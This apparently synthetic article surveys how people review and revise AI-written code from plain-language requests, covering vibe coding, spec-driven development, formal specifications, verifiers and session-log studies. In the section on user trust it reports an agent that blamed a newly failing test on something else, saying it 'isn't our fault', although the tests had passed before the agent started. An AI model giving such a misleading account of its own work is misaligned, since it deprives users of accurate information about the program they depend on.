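# Human Review and Revision of AI-Generated Code Written from Natural-Language Specifications

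## How a program is made by request, review and revision

People can now make software without writing code. They describe in ordinary language what a program should do, an AI system writes the code (the programming-language text that a computer runs), and they look at the result and ask for changes until it suits them. Some are professional programmers who could have written the code themselves. Others have never programmed and can judge only their own request and how the finished program behaves.

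The practice works only if users can state a goal well enough for the system to act on it, and can notice when the program departs from that goal. Researchers study how well people do both, whether written specifications or better tools help them, and whether the records of their sessions can improve later AI models.

### From goal to acceptance

The user starts with a goal. They may have only a sentence in mind, or they may write a specification of what the program must do, which can be anything from a paragraph of ordinary language to a formula a machine can check. The user then gives the request to a coding agent, an AI system that can write and change code in a project's files, run commands and tests, and report back, whereas a language model on its own only returns text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one such agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking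 action and verifying results. The agent searches the project for the relevant code, edits it and runs tests, often repeating these steps several times before the user sees anything.

A test is a small program that runs another program on a known input and compares the output with an answer chosen beforehand. A test for a sales report might supply two orders, of £10 and £20, and require a total of £30. A test only catches results that differ from the expected answer. If an agent misreads the request and writes both the program and its tests from that misreading, the tests can all pass even though the program is wrong.

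The user therefore does the next check. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the user asks for a "like" button, the agent edits the code and runs the tests, and the user tries the button by hand before writing the next request. A user who can program may also read the code. Reading a whole program is slow, so programmers usually read a diff, which shows the lines that a change removes and adds. When several people share a codebase, they normally see the diff in a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is added to the project. On the code-hosting site GitHub, reviewers can discuss the change line by line and see the results of automated tests before anyone merges it, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Most of a pull request page is of little use to someone who cannot read code. The verification burden is the time and skill a person needs to decide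 whether generated code does what they wanted, and it varies a great deal from person to person.

If the result falls short, the user sends a revision request, a message asking for a change to code the AI has already produced. Researchers also count pushback, meaning messages that correct, reject or report a failure in the agent's last output. The two partly overlap. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers thought aloud while building software with AI. One programmer tried out his application, found that it needed a stop button he had not planned, and asked for one. This was a revision request but not pushback, because it reported no fault. Another pasted error messages from his browser and asked for fixes, which was both.

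The cycle ends when the programmer accepts the result, but programmers also accept changes provisionally along the way. Sarkar and Drosos describe a loop in which the programmer sets a goal, prompts the model, reviews the code, accepts or rejects the change, tests the application, identifies problems, then refines the prompt or edits by hand, and repeats. Because the programmer accepts a change before testing it, clicking "accept" may mean only that they want to try it. Final acceptance can also be partial. One of the programmers was content with a diagram that he estimated was 80% of the way there.

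### From restricted English to coding agents

Programming in ordinary language is an old ambition, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra criticized in a 1979 essay on its "foolishness". Many early systems restricted the language. In Inform 7, a tool for writing interactive fiction, the source text reads as English but has to follow a fixed grammar. Other researchers trained models to translate a freely worded question into a formal query, and let users correct a bad translation in words. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) examined such corrections and concluded that users could be expected to miss errors in the more complex queries. *NL-EDIT* (2021) presented a model that converts a user's comment into a sequence of edits to the faulty database query. In this work, users made requests, checked the results and described revisions in words,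 but for single queries rather than whole programs.

General code models brought the cycle to ordinary software. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) traces this from GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021 as a form of autocomplete, through ChatGPT, which made code generation conversational in late 2022, to agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, which spread from early 2025. On 2 February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named one way of working with these tools "vibe coding". He wrote that he accepted every change, no longer read the diffs and pasted error messages back without comment. The term now means making software by prompting and judging the results while reading little or none of the code. Spec-driven development, a more deliberate approach, took shape the same year. The user writes a specification before the agent writes code,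 and uses it to guide the work. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) examined three tools sold under that label, Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl, and found that the definition was still changing. Kiro takes a team through requirements, design and a list of tasks, according to Agentic Software Engineering's *Spec-Driven Development*, while with Tessl people maintain the specification instead of the code.

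### Why a user leaves the code alone

Many users do not edit the code because they lack the skill. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman with a background in educational management and none in software. She wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, tested it and got its bugs corrected. Her success shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. About 46% of the non-developers said they never code without AI. Non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that they send a new prompt instead of debugging by hand, and that they sometimes give up because they cannot understand the AI's code.

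These are self-reports, and the groups are not sharply divided. Participants classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, and 25 of the 96 whom the researchers could match chose a different group the second time. The group labels no longer predicted how people checked and debugged once the analysis accounted for how much they coded without AI, how long they had used the tools and how many hours a week they spent on them. People who coded more without AI tended to check more and reprompt less.

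Other users never see the code because the product hides it. An app-building tool may offer only a chat box and a running preview. Its user may be a capable programmer who would edit the code if the tool allowed it.

A third obstacle arises in spec-as-source, the strictest form of spec-driven development, where people edit only the specification and the agent regenerates the code from it. Conffab's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, a repost of Böckeler's definitions, gives the rule as "the human never touches the code". The rule exists because the next regeneration could overwrite any repair made by hand. An engineer may read the code, find the faulty line and know what should replace it, but still has to put the correction into the specification.

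Some programmers can edit the code but choose not to, as Karpathy did. When prompting stops working, they can still open the file and change it themselves. The programmers whom Sarkar and Drosos watched moved back and forth between prompting and manual editing. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that the experienced developers in its study avoided pure vibe coding altogether. According to research cited in *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025), more advanced students amended code more often, while less experienced students worked more through prompts.

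Much of the evidence about the cycle comes from people who can program. Sarkar and Drosos planned to compare programmers with non-programmers but dropped the comparison because none of their videos showed a user without programming expertise. The largest collections of session logs (records of the requests, the agent's actions, the code and the user's replies) also lean towards programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who installed a logging tool and kept their projects public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, also from public GitHub projects, but 5,785 of them come from SWE-chat, so the two collections are not independent. Neither is likely to include someone like a shop manager who builds a sales report in a chat window.

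Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" in a different sense, for any session in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the user committed (saved to the project's history). By that definition, 41% of the logged sessions qualify. The definition depends only on who wrote the code, so a developer who read every line before committing it would still count as a vibe coder.

### A worked example: last week's sales

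Suppose a shop manager who cannot program asks an agent for a program that shows last week's sales total. The program adds up the value of every order and displays £12,400. This seems too high to the manager, because a normal week brings in about £11,000. The manager remembers that some customers got their money back and tells the agent to "leave out refunds". The new program displays £10,900, which looks right, so the manager starts using the program.

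The revised program's total is wrong by £500. The manager wanted to know how much money the shop had kept, but the agent took "refunds" to mean orders with a refund. The program therefore skips all of those orders, including those where the customer returned one item and paid for the rest.

| Orders last week | Order value | Money refunded | First program | Revised program | What the manager meant |
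|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | £10,900 | £0 | £10,900 | £10,900 | £10,900 |
| Full refund | £900 | £900 | £900 | £0 | £0 |
| Partial refund | £600 | £100 | £600 | £0 | £500 |
| Total | £12,400 | £1,000 | £12,400 | £10,900 | £11,400 |

The wrong total is closer to what the manager expected than the correct one, £11,400, so checking the figure against a normal week, though sensible, made the faulty program seem more plausible. To find the error, the manager would have had to read the code or add up a few orders by hand, including a partly refunded one.

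A programmer who looked at the first version could have repaired it in one line. In simplified code, with a minus sign marking the line removed and a plus sign the line added, the diff would be:

```
  for each order placed last week:
-     add order.value to total
+     add (order.value - order.refunded) to total
```

The agent's revision changed the same line in a different way:

```
  for each order placed last week:
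-     add order.value to total
+     if order.refunded is 0, add order.value to total
```

Both changes are fair readings of "leave out refunds". The manager's three words do not decide between them, and the edit does.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses x for the conversation so far, y for the model's response and o for the user's next message. If y′ is the revised output, the manager's session can be written as (x, y, o, y′).

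| Symbol | Stands for | In the manager's session |
|---|---|---|
| x | the request, with any earlier conversation | a program that shows last week's sales total |
| y | the first output | a program that counts every order in full (£12,400) |
| o | the follow-up | "leave out refunds" |
| y′ | the revised output | a program that skips every order with a refund (£10,900) |

Longer sessions chain such records together. If o₀ is the opening request, y₁ the first program and o₁ the follow-up, then the history before the second program is x₂ = (o₀, y₁, o₁), and y′ is y₂. The manager's next message would be o₂. If the manager is satisfied and closes the window, there is no o₂. If the manager types "perfect, thanks", the log records approval of a program that is off by £500, and someone reading the log can't tell whether the manager checked the program carefully before accepting it.

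If the user had been able to edit the program, the log would also contain a corrected version, and comparing it with y would locate the fault and show the intended rule. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats edits as feedback of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problem. The shop manager has the same stake but cannot edit the program. Edits can be mistaken. They also show what the user changed but not why, so *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) uses them to infer a written description of what the user prefers. The manager's log, by contrast, contains a stated wish but no example of a program that fulfils it.

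Sarkar and Drosos found a real case that resembles the invented one. A programmer building an exchange-rate application wanted historical rates for a range of dates, but did not mention the range in his request. The model supplied a picker for a single date, which seemed good enough, so he kept it and moved on. Later he explicitly asked for a range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched rates for only one date. He thought this happened because he had left the earlier version unchanged.

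## What theory says about stating goals and checking results

### One request, many programs

More than one program usually fits a request written in ordinary language. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which returns 1, 2, 3, 4, or discarding every number that occurs more than once, which returns 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write the first program, so a user who wanted the second gets the wrong code, even though it runs without an error and looks right.

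Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, write I(d) for the set of programs that are feasible readings of a description d. The user has one of these programs in mind. If others in the set behave differently, the description alone cannot identify the one the user intends.

The user's intent is usually a set as well. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, use U for the set of all programs the user would be content with. For example, someone who wants to download a project with the tool git may not mind whether the program first tries to install git on a machine that already has it. A program is correct if it belongs to U. No computer can test this directly, because only the user knows which programs belong to U, and a user who cannot read code cannot test it by reading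 the program.

A vague request is harmful only when the resulting program falls outside U. In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, Syme (2025) argues that what people call ambiguity is often useful generality. He compares natural language programming to constraint programming, where a programmer states conditions and accepts any solution that meets them. "Remove duplicates" doesn't specify how the program searches the list, which few users would want to decide. It also doesn't specify which numbers stay in the list, which users do care about, and the wording doesn't indicate that only the second gap matters.

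### Dijkstra's objection

*On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979) questions whether building machines that people could instruct in their native tongues would make users' lives easier. Proponents accepted that such machines would be more complicated, but expected them to carry more of the burden. Dijkstra argued that communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can increase the load on both sides rather than just redivide a fixed amount of work between person and machine.

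The software engineer Vivek Haldar, in *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, divides that extra work into four tasks: stating the intent, interpreting it, checking that the meaning was preserved, and resolving ambiguity. A coding agent takes over most of the interpreting. The user no longer needs to learn a programming language, but still has to state the goal, check the result and clear up misunderstandings.

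Dijkstra also argued that formal notation prevents mistakes. Formal texts follow a few simple rules, so violations are easy to see. Programming languages had already turned many silly mistakes into error messages, where earlier machines would have produced wrong answers. Ordinary language lacks this protection, and he wrote that its naturalness comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". As evidence, he cited the history of mathematics, which in his account stalled while it remained verbal and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole introduced symbols.

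This is an argument by analogy, and one of its predictions now looks wrong. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to make as to use, but companies now sell them. Syme (2025), in *On Natural Language Programming*, holds that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks people care about. That answers the doubt about whether such machines could work, but it does not show that their users do less work in total once they have checked the results. Writing the instructions well also still takes some of the care that Dijkstra thought people were trying to escape.

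### Whether dialogue removes the ambiguity

The most direct reply to Dijkstra is that nobody has to get the request right in one message. In *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, Brooker (2025) points out that almost all programs have always begun as natural language. Customers describe what they need, and programmers fill the gaps with common sense and knowledge of similar projects. When that is not enough, they ask questions, such as whether a "daily average" should be the mean or the median. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thinks language models let the computer join this conversation. On his account, the specification develops through rounds of correction, and critics who count these rounds as failures do so because they wrongly treat the dialogue as a single act of translation.

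Haldar adds that many applications have no clear standard of correctness at the start. People discover what they want from a social media app by building and trying it. He accepts Dijkstra's case for formal precision in operating systems and compilers but rejects it for most of the software built on top of them. This division is too neat, because an ordinary business program can have a right answer, such as the shop manager's sales total, before anyone builds it.

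Dialogue resolves an ambiguity only after someone has noticed it, and Brooker concedes that it may not be obvious that the current answer is wrong and another round is needed. Earlier optimism about natural language programming also depended on users being able to recognize a wrong result. In *Programming with Natural Language Is Actually Going to Work*, Wolfram (2010) had expected to need test examples to help users choose between possible programs, but found that a request usually had one "obvious" reading, which his software could put first while letting users click to select others. He also insisted that the programs be short and readable, because otherwise users could not easily tell whether they had got what they wanted, but this safeguard does not help people who cannot read the code.

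The agent could instead notice the ambiguity and ask about it. One way to detect ambiguity is to have a model write the same program many times. If the versions behave differently, the request probably has several readings, and the differences suggest what to ask. Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption behind this method with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. They grouped each model's programs for a task by their behavior on test inputs. If all the programs fell into one group and that group was wrong, they counted it as a "detrimental semantic collapse".

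No finite number of samples can prove that a model will never produce a different reading of the specification. But log δ / log(1 − ε) matching programs, rounded up, are enough to show with confidence 1 − δ that a new program would differ with probability at most ε. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and ε = 0.1, that is 29 programs.

Collapse affected over 10% of tasks in MBPP, a collection of beginners' programming problems, and 32% in the harder LiveCodeBench. One MBPP problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. The rate rose to over 50% on some versions of MBPP whose descriptions had been deliberately made incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory.

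The figures for the original problems are weaker evidence about ambiguity, because a model that makes the same plain mistake every time also counts as collapsed, whether or not the description was vague. The rise after the descriptions got worse is better evidence. It shows that a model can repeat one wrong reading so consistently that comparing its drafts gives no reason to ask for clarification. Someone who doesn't already know the intended program can't tell a consistent wrong reading from a consistent right one.

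*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents ask for missing information, includes requests such as "clean up" the data. In single-turn tests, agents most often failed by silently making an assumption, for example that cleaning up always means deleting rows with missing values. Some agents asked only general questions such as "Can you provide more details?", which do not tell the user what is unclear. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) studied requests for chart-drawing code and concluded that dialogue is a practical way to resolve ambiguity. However, some requests stayed unresolved after the dialogue, and further dialogue sometimes made the results worse.

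### Turning intent into something a machine can check

Another way to handle ambiguity is to write part of the intent in a form precise enough for a computer to test. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for the automatic translation of informal user intent into a set of formal, checkable specifications. This differs from most spec-driven development, where the specification stays in ordinary language and no machine can check the code against it.

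The specifications range from a single example to a complete description of the program. For "remove duplicates", with the repeated numbers gone entirely, they look like this:

| Form | Example | What it can catch | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 must give 1, 3, 4 | Wrong results on the chosen inputs | Know the right answer to a few cases |
| Code contract | A rule, inside the program, that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | Violations on any input the program actually meets, at the moment they happen | Judge whether a general rule is right and complete |
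| Logical contract | The same rule, stated for every possible list | Violations on any possible input, before anyone uses the program | Judge a rule written in logic, and have a tool that can prove the code obeys it |
| Domain-specific language | A full description in a notation made for one kind of task | Departures from the description, because verified tools generate the code from it | Find a notation that covers the task, and judge the whole description |

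Tests require the least of users, because someone who cannot program can often say what the right answer is for a small case. The shop manager, for example, could have given the right total for one partly refunded order. It is harder to know which case to try. Lahiri recommends testing cases where different readings of the request give different results. TiCoder, a tool that shows users candidate tests, chooses its questions this way.

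A code contract covers inputs that nobody thought of in advance. It may include a precondition, which must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The program checks these conditions as it runs, which slows it down a little and reveals a fault only when something triggers it. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, which is useful for rules a model can write unaided.

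Contracts can also allow more than they appear to, including results a user would be unlikely to accept. To express the stricter reading of "remove duplicates", Lahiri gives a postcondition with two parts: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. This excludes 1, 2, 3, 4 but allows 1, 3, 4, 4, because 4 occurs once in the input and the postcondition doesn't limit how often it appears in the result.

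Logical contracts need a specialized language such as Dafny. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets its contract on every possible input. The most complete specifications are written in a domain-specific language, from which verified tools can generate the code. Lahiri cites 3DGen, a system that turned prose standards for 20 network protocol formats into formal descriptions, from which such tools generated programs to read the data. This approach resembles spec-as-source, except that the description has an exact meaning.

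The user's part becomes harder towards that end of the range. Non-programmers cannot easily inspect the usual formal specifications, so *FlowCheck* (2026), a system for people who vibe-code web apps, uses a simpler language that describes things a user can see, such as actions, page elements and flows of information. This language is less expressive, but its intended readers have a chance of noticing when a rule is wrong.

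A specification can be too strict, rejecting programs the user would accept, or too loose, allowing programs the user would not. The literature has no settled names for these faults. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it never rejects correct behaviour and "complete" if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) swaps the two terms, calling a specification "sound" if it allows only intended behaviour and "complete" if it allows all intended behaviour.

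Lahiri describes a way to estimate from tests whether a specification is too strict or too loose. A specification that fails on a known correct answer is too strict. To check for looseness, one alters the correct answers and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. The method exposed a fault in a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty list always satisfied it.

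### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof covers every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. But it shows only that the code meets the specification, not that the specification matches what the user meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier will prove that it does. The paper's benchmark uses 182 pairs of Dafny programs and English requirements in which the program's contract does not match the requirement. By design, all 182 programs passed verification.

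Councilman and colleagues use sets to describe the limit of verification. Let s be a formal specification, S the set of programs that satisfy it, and U the set of programs the user wants. A verifier can establish that a program p belongs to S, but the user needs p to belong to U. Even a good specification leaves out details that the user never mentioned, so S will normally contain all of U and other programs too. A proof that p is in S therefore rules out some unwanted programs but does not show that p is in U. If an AI system wrote s and misread the request, S may not contain the programs the user wanted.

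They built a system, Astrogator, to make this last step manageable for someone who cannot program. It works on code written in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers remotely. A "formal query", such as "install numpy", states the goal in a restricted language that resembles English, and the user confirms that it matches what they meant. A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the exact package name on each operating system, so the user does not have to judge them. The verifier then compares the query with the generated code. It can also list what the code does or assumes beyond the query, for the user to approve or reject. Councilman and colleagues say the user has to check the query because nobody else knows the intent.

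The researchers tested the verifier on 1,260 programs, ten from each of six language models for each of 21 tasks. By the researchers' own tests, 334 of the programs were correct. The verifier accepted 277 of these and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones. Of the 347 programs it accepted, 79.8% were correct, compared with 26.5% before filtering. The researchers wrote the formal queries by hand, so the experiment did not test whether an AI system could produce them or whether users would notice a bad one. The models, which included GPT-4 and several small open ones, are also well behind current systems.

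Of the 70 incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, 49 came from a single task, copying a file from one location to another. In Ansible this can mean copying within the remote machine, or between that machine and the "controller" that sends it commands. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but when they tried a request of this kind on the six models, all six produced only code that copied from the controller. The verifier accepted the 49 programs because they would have worked if the controller had held a file with the right contents. Its output listed that assumption, and a user could have rejected it, but the experiment left out the step in which users review assumptions. Without this task, about 93% of the accepted programs would have been correct.

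Amster and colleagues try to automate part of the comparison between a formal specification and the original requirement. In their tool, claimcheck, one model translates the specification back into plain English without access to the requirement, and another model compares that translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the back-translation showed that the contract described a list without its last element.

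On the Dafny examples, claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly flagged about 8% of the matching ones. On statements in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, it missed nearly 12% of the mismatches. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, depending on the language, when the translator could read the requirement. The test cases were short textbook programs and competition problems, and people or scripts had introduced the faults deliberately. The tool also compares a specification only with the written requirement, so if the requirement is ambiguous, the two can agree while the user means something else.

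### An illustrative model of verification burden

Somebody therefore has to check the code, a specification or a running program, and this takes time. The small model below illustrates the trade-off between the user's time and errors. Its numbers are invented, and the model does not come from any of the works discussed above.

Suppose an agent produces a draft and the user reviews it. A share a of drafts is correct, and the user always accepts a correct draft. If the draft is wrong, the user accepts it anyway with probability m, the chance of missing the error. Otherwise the user rejects it and the agent tries again. The chance that a round ends in acceptance is

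A = a + (1 − a)m

The share of accepted programs that are wrong is (1 − a)m / A, and the expected number of rounds is 1/A. If each review takes t minutes, the expected reviewing time is t/A.

| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that are correct, a | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of missing an error, m | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Minutes per review, t | 4 | 20 |
| Chance of acceptance per round, A | 0.80 | 0.64 |
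| Expected rounds | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Expected reviewing time | 5 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Accepted programs that are wrong | 25% | about 6% |

Careful review takes about 26 extra minutes per accepted program and lowers the share of accepted programs that are wrong by about 19 percentage points. It saves time overall if a wrong program wastes more than 140 minutes of the user's time on average. That is probably true of a report that a shop relies on every week, but not of a throwaway chart. The user has to guess how much time an error would waste before knowing whether the program has one.

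The quality of the drafts matters as much as the care of the reviewer. If 90% of drafts were correct, only about 5% of the programs accepted after quick review would be wrong, slightly less than after careful review when 60% of drafts are correct. Astrogator's verifier missed only 7.6% of incorrect programs, fewer than the careful reviewer in the table, but a fifth of the programs it accepted were wrong because nearly three-quarters of the drafts were wrong.

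The model simplifies a good deal. It ignores the fact that reviewers sometimes reject correct work, as Astrogator's verifier did with 17% of the correct programs. Some errors are much easier to see than others, so a single value of m is at best an average, and how often people miss errors must be measured in experiments. The model also leaves out the time spent writing messages and waiting for new drafts, and it assumes that the user never gives up.

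The most important assumption is that drafts are independent, so that each new one has the same chance of being correct whatever came before. The collapse that Richter and Papadakis found directly challenges this assumption. In the extreme case, the agent reads 60% of requests correctly on every draft and misreads the other 40% in the same way on every draft. A user who keeps retrying a misread request will eventually accept a wrong program, so 40% of accepted programs are wrong under either quick or careful review. Quick review takes about 6 minutes on average and careful review 92, because the careful user rejects the same mistake an average of nine times before missing it.

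In practice, a user who spots an error usually describes it, which changes the request. A good description makes the next draft more likely to be right, but the agent can misread an ambiguous one. If the user only asks the agent to try again, it may produce the same program.

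## What recorded sessions show about requests and corrections

Whether a second draft is better than the first depends partly on what the user noticed and how they described it. To study this, some researchers watched or interviewed a small number of people, which helps explain why users word requests as they do and why they skip checks. Others analysed thousands of session logs, which show how often users object and to what, though the logs come mainly from programmers who chose to make them public.

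### Programmers thinking aloud

Sarkar and Drosos started with 35 YouTube and Twitch videos in which people described their work as vibe coding. They chose five for close analysis because these showed most of a realistic project, with few cuts and plenty of commentary. Two of the five covered the same project, so the findings come from four programmers working in early 2025. One made an animated diagram, one added features to her gaming website, one built a chat tool for asking questions about code, and one built a service for tailoring job applications.

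These programmers made both vague and exact requests. The maker of the diagram specified that arrowheads should point to the middle of the boxes, but asked only for the space to grow "significantly". The chat tool's developer began with a very short request for code to create conversations. When the result disappointed him, he named the functions and variables to change and pasted in an example of the output he expected. He said he started with "very dumb questions" and gave more detail if the model got confused. A short first prompt let him find out with little effort how much detail the model needed.

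More detail did not always help. The diagram's maker struggled to describe the arrows in words. While planning a matchmaking feature, the owner of the gaming site asked how the AI could give her what she wanted if she didn't know what that was. In every project the programmers' aims grew as they tried out what the agent had built, which supports Haldar's point that people often discover their requirements by building.

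The programmers checked code by skimming it, and one accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. They judged a change partly by the size of the coloured blocks that mark added and removed lines, then looked for the names of functions they expected the program to call. They also skimmed to learn how the program was laid out, so they could judge later changes faster. This requires knowing roughly what the code should look like. Expertise shortened each review, but Sarkar and Drosos did not count the errors the programmers missed, so the videos cannot show how much accuracy was lost for speed.

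The programmers usually edited by hand when a change was too small to be worth a prompt or the agent's version was nearly right. The website owner sometimes stopped the agent partway because she had found the right place in the code before it did. When a program failed, the programmers sometimes pasted the error back to the agent. Otherwise, they worked out a likely cause and either fixed it themselves or told the agent exactly what to fix. The diagram's maker refused to fix one error himself because he wanted to stay true to Karpathy's description of vibe coding.

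His refusal points to a weakness in this evidence, since all four were performing for an audience. One programmer skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving. A viewer told the website owner that reviewing code was not vibe coding. Programmers working alone may check more or less than these did.

### Students who seldom opened the code

For *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), Geng, Mulla and colleagues watched 19 university students use Replit, a browser-based tool that shows a chat panel and a working preview of the app but hides the code until the user opens it. Nine came from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. Each had an hour to build a personal budgeting app while thinking aloud.

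The researchers labelled 1,830 actions. Almost 64% were attempts to use the app, and about 21% were prompts. Only 7% involved reading or editing code or error logs, although a tutorial had shown the students how to open the code. When they did open it, they mostly read it. Only five of the 19 students made any edits, for a total of 13.

The students also tested narrowly. They tried ordinary uses of the app 1,067 times but unusual inputs, such as a negative number or an empty field, only 26 times, and nobody wrote an automated test. Many students ran into so many basic faults that they may never have got far enough for unusual inputs to matter, so the low number may be due as much to the state of the apps as to the students' habits. Still, ordinary use would easily miss an error like the one in the shop manager's sales report, which affected only orders with refunds.

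About 61% of the students' prompts dealt with faults. On average, 29% of an introductory student's prompts were complaints about a fault with almost no useful detail, such as "it's still not working", compared with 8% for advanced students. Seven of the ten advanced students referred to particular pieces of code in their complaints, but only one of the nine introductory students did. A complaint without detail doesn't identify where the draft failed, so it adds little to a request to try again.

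Four of the 19 students gave up on repairs and restarted the whole project. Three of them restarted to simplify the work for the AI, for example by asking for one thing at a time. All 19 were learning to program at one university, so even the beginners knew more about programming than many people who build apps this way.

### What users report about intent and trust

*Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 11 people who had tried vibe coding and an analysis of 134 Reddit and LinkedIn posts with more than 5,000 comments. One interviewee had no programming experience before vibe coding, and the others had 4 to 46 years. The researchers chose not to count how many people held each view, so the findings show a range of experiences but not how common each one is.

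Users complained that agents misinterpreted them and that small changes in wording had odd effects. After one user told the agent to behave like the best senior programmer, it stopped writing certain tests. In long conversations, agents forgot earlier decisions or kept proposing a fix that had already failed. Some users dealt with this by starting a new conversation at the first sign of trouble, as the programmers in the videos sometimes did. Others kept rules and project notes in files that the tool added to every request.

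Pimenova and colleagues describe a range of ways of working. At one end, the user makes the design decisions and delegates the coding. At the other, the agent also makes some of the design decisions. In their theory, users move towards the agent-led end as they trust the agent more. Greater trust lets users stay absorbed in the work, which many of them value, but it also lets more bad code through.

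Code review fits badly with vibe coding. Some users advised reading the code line by line, while others thought this defeated the purpose. One said that working fast and reviewing constantly left them mentally exhausted at the end of the day. Some had an AI model review the code, but the researchers note that it is unclear how well this works compared with human review.

Many users were relaxed about weekend projects and private tools but careful with passwords or safety-critical systems. Adjusting trust to the stakes is sensible if the errors prevented justify the extra checking, but users also need reliable information about the state of the program. One interviewee's agent reported that all the tests had passed except one that "isn't our fault", although the tests had worked before the agent started.

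Posts on LinkedIn, where people usually write under their own names, were more favourable than those on Reddit, where most users are pseudonymous.

### How often users object

SWE-chat makes it possible to count some of this behaviour. As of September 2026, it contains almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 prompts from 589 users and over 700 projects. Entire.io's logging tool saves each session with the resulting commit and records which lines the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues used language models to label the prompts and sessions because there were too many for people to read.

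Understanding existing code was the most common identifiable purpose, at 18% of prompts, compared with 12% for writing new code.

The figures on objections come from sessions with Claude Code, which make up about 69% of the collection. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's work in response. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. This fits Richter and Papadakis's finding that a model can settle on one reading of an unclear request without showing doubt, though 3% is not necessarily too low, since many prompts need no clarification.

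The 46% is not the agent's error rate, because the judges counted a message as pushback if it changed the direction or scope of a task, as in "on second thought, skip the tests", even when the agent had done what the user first asked. The labels are also unreliable. Two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of cases, but the model that labelled the whole collection matched their final labels on 79 of 100 prompts. If all its errors ran in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. A stronger model scored 83%, but the researchers chose the cheaper one because each judgment required reading the session up to that point.

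Users objected most often in the group of requests about the visible parts of websites and apps, where they did so after 74% of prompts. This may be partly because such things are hard to describe, as the diagram's maker found, and partly because users can see at once when the result is wrong, whereas they may not notice a hidden error in a calculation.

Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes any code. The step that ends this planning makes up only 0.1% of the agent's actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Users were apparently reading the plan and stopping the agent before it acted.

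Baumann and colleagues limited these counts to Claude Code so that they could compare them with *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. They found broadly similar patterns in how long the agent works between prompts. In SWE-chat the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. However, the agent stopped to ask clarifying questions much less often in SWE-chat than in Anthropic's study. The two samples may contain different users and tasks, so the 3% is not a fixed property of the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), another Anthropic study, uses SWE-chat to illustrate different levels of developer expertise.

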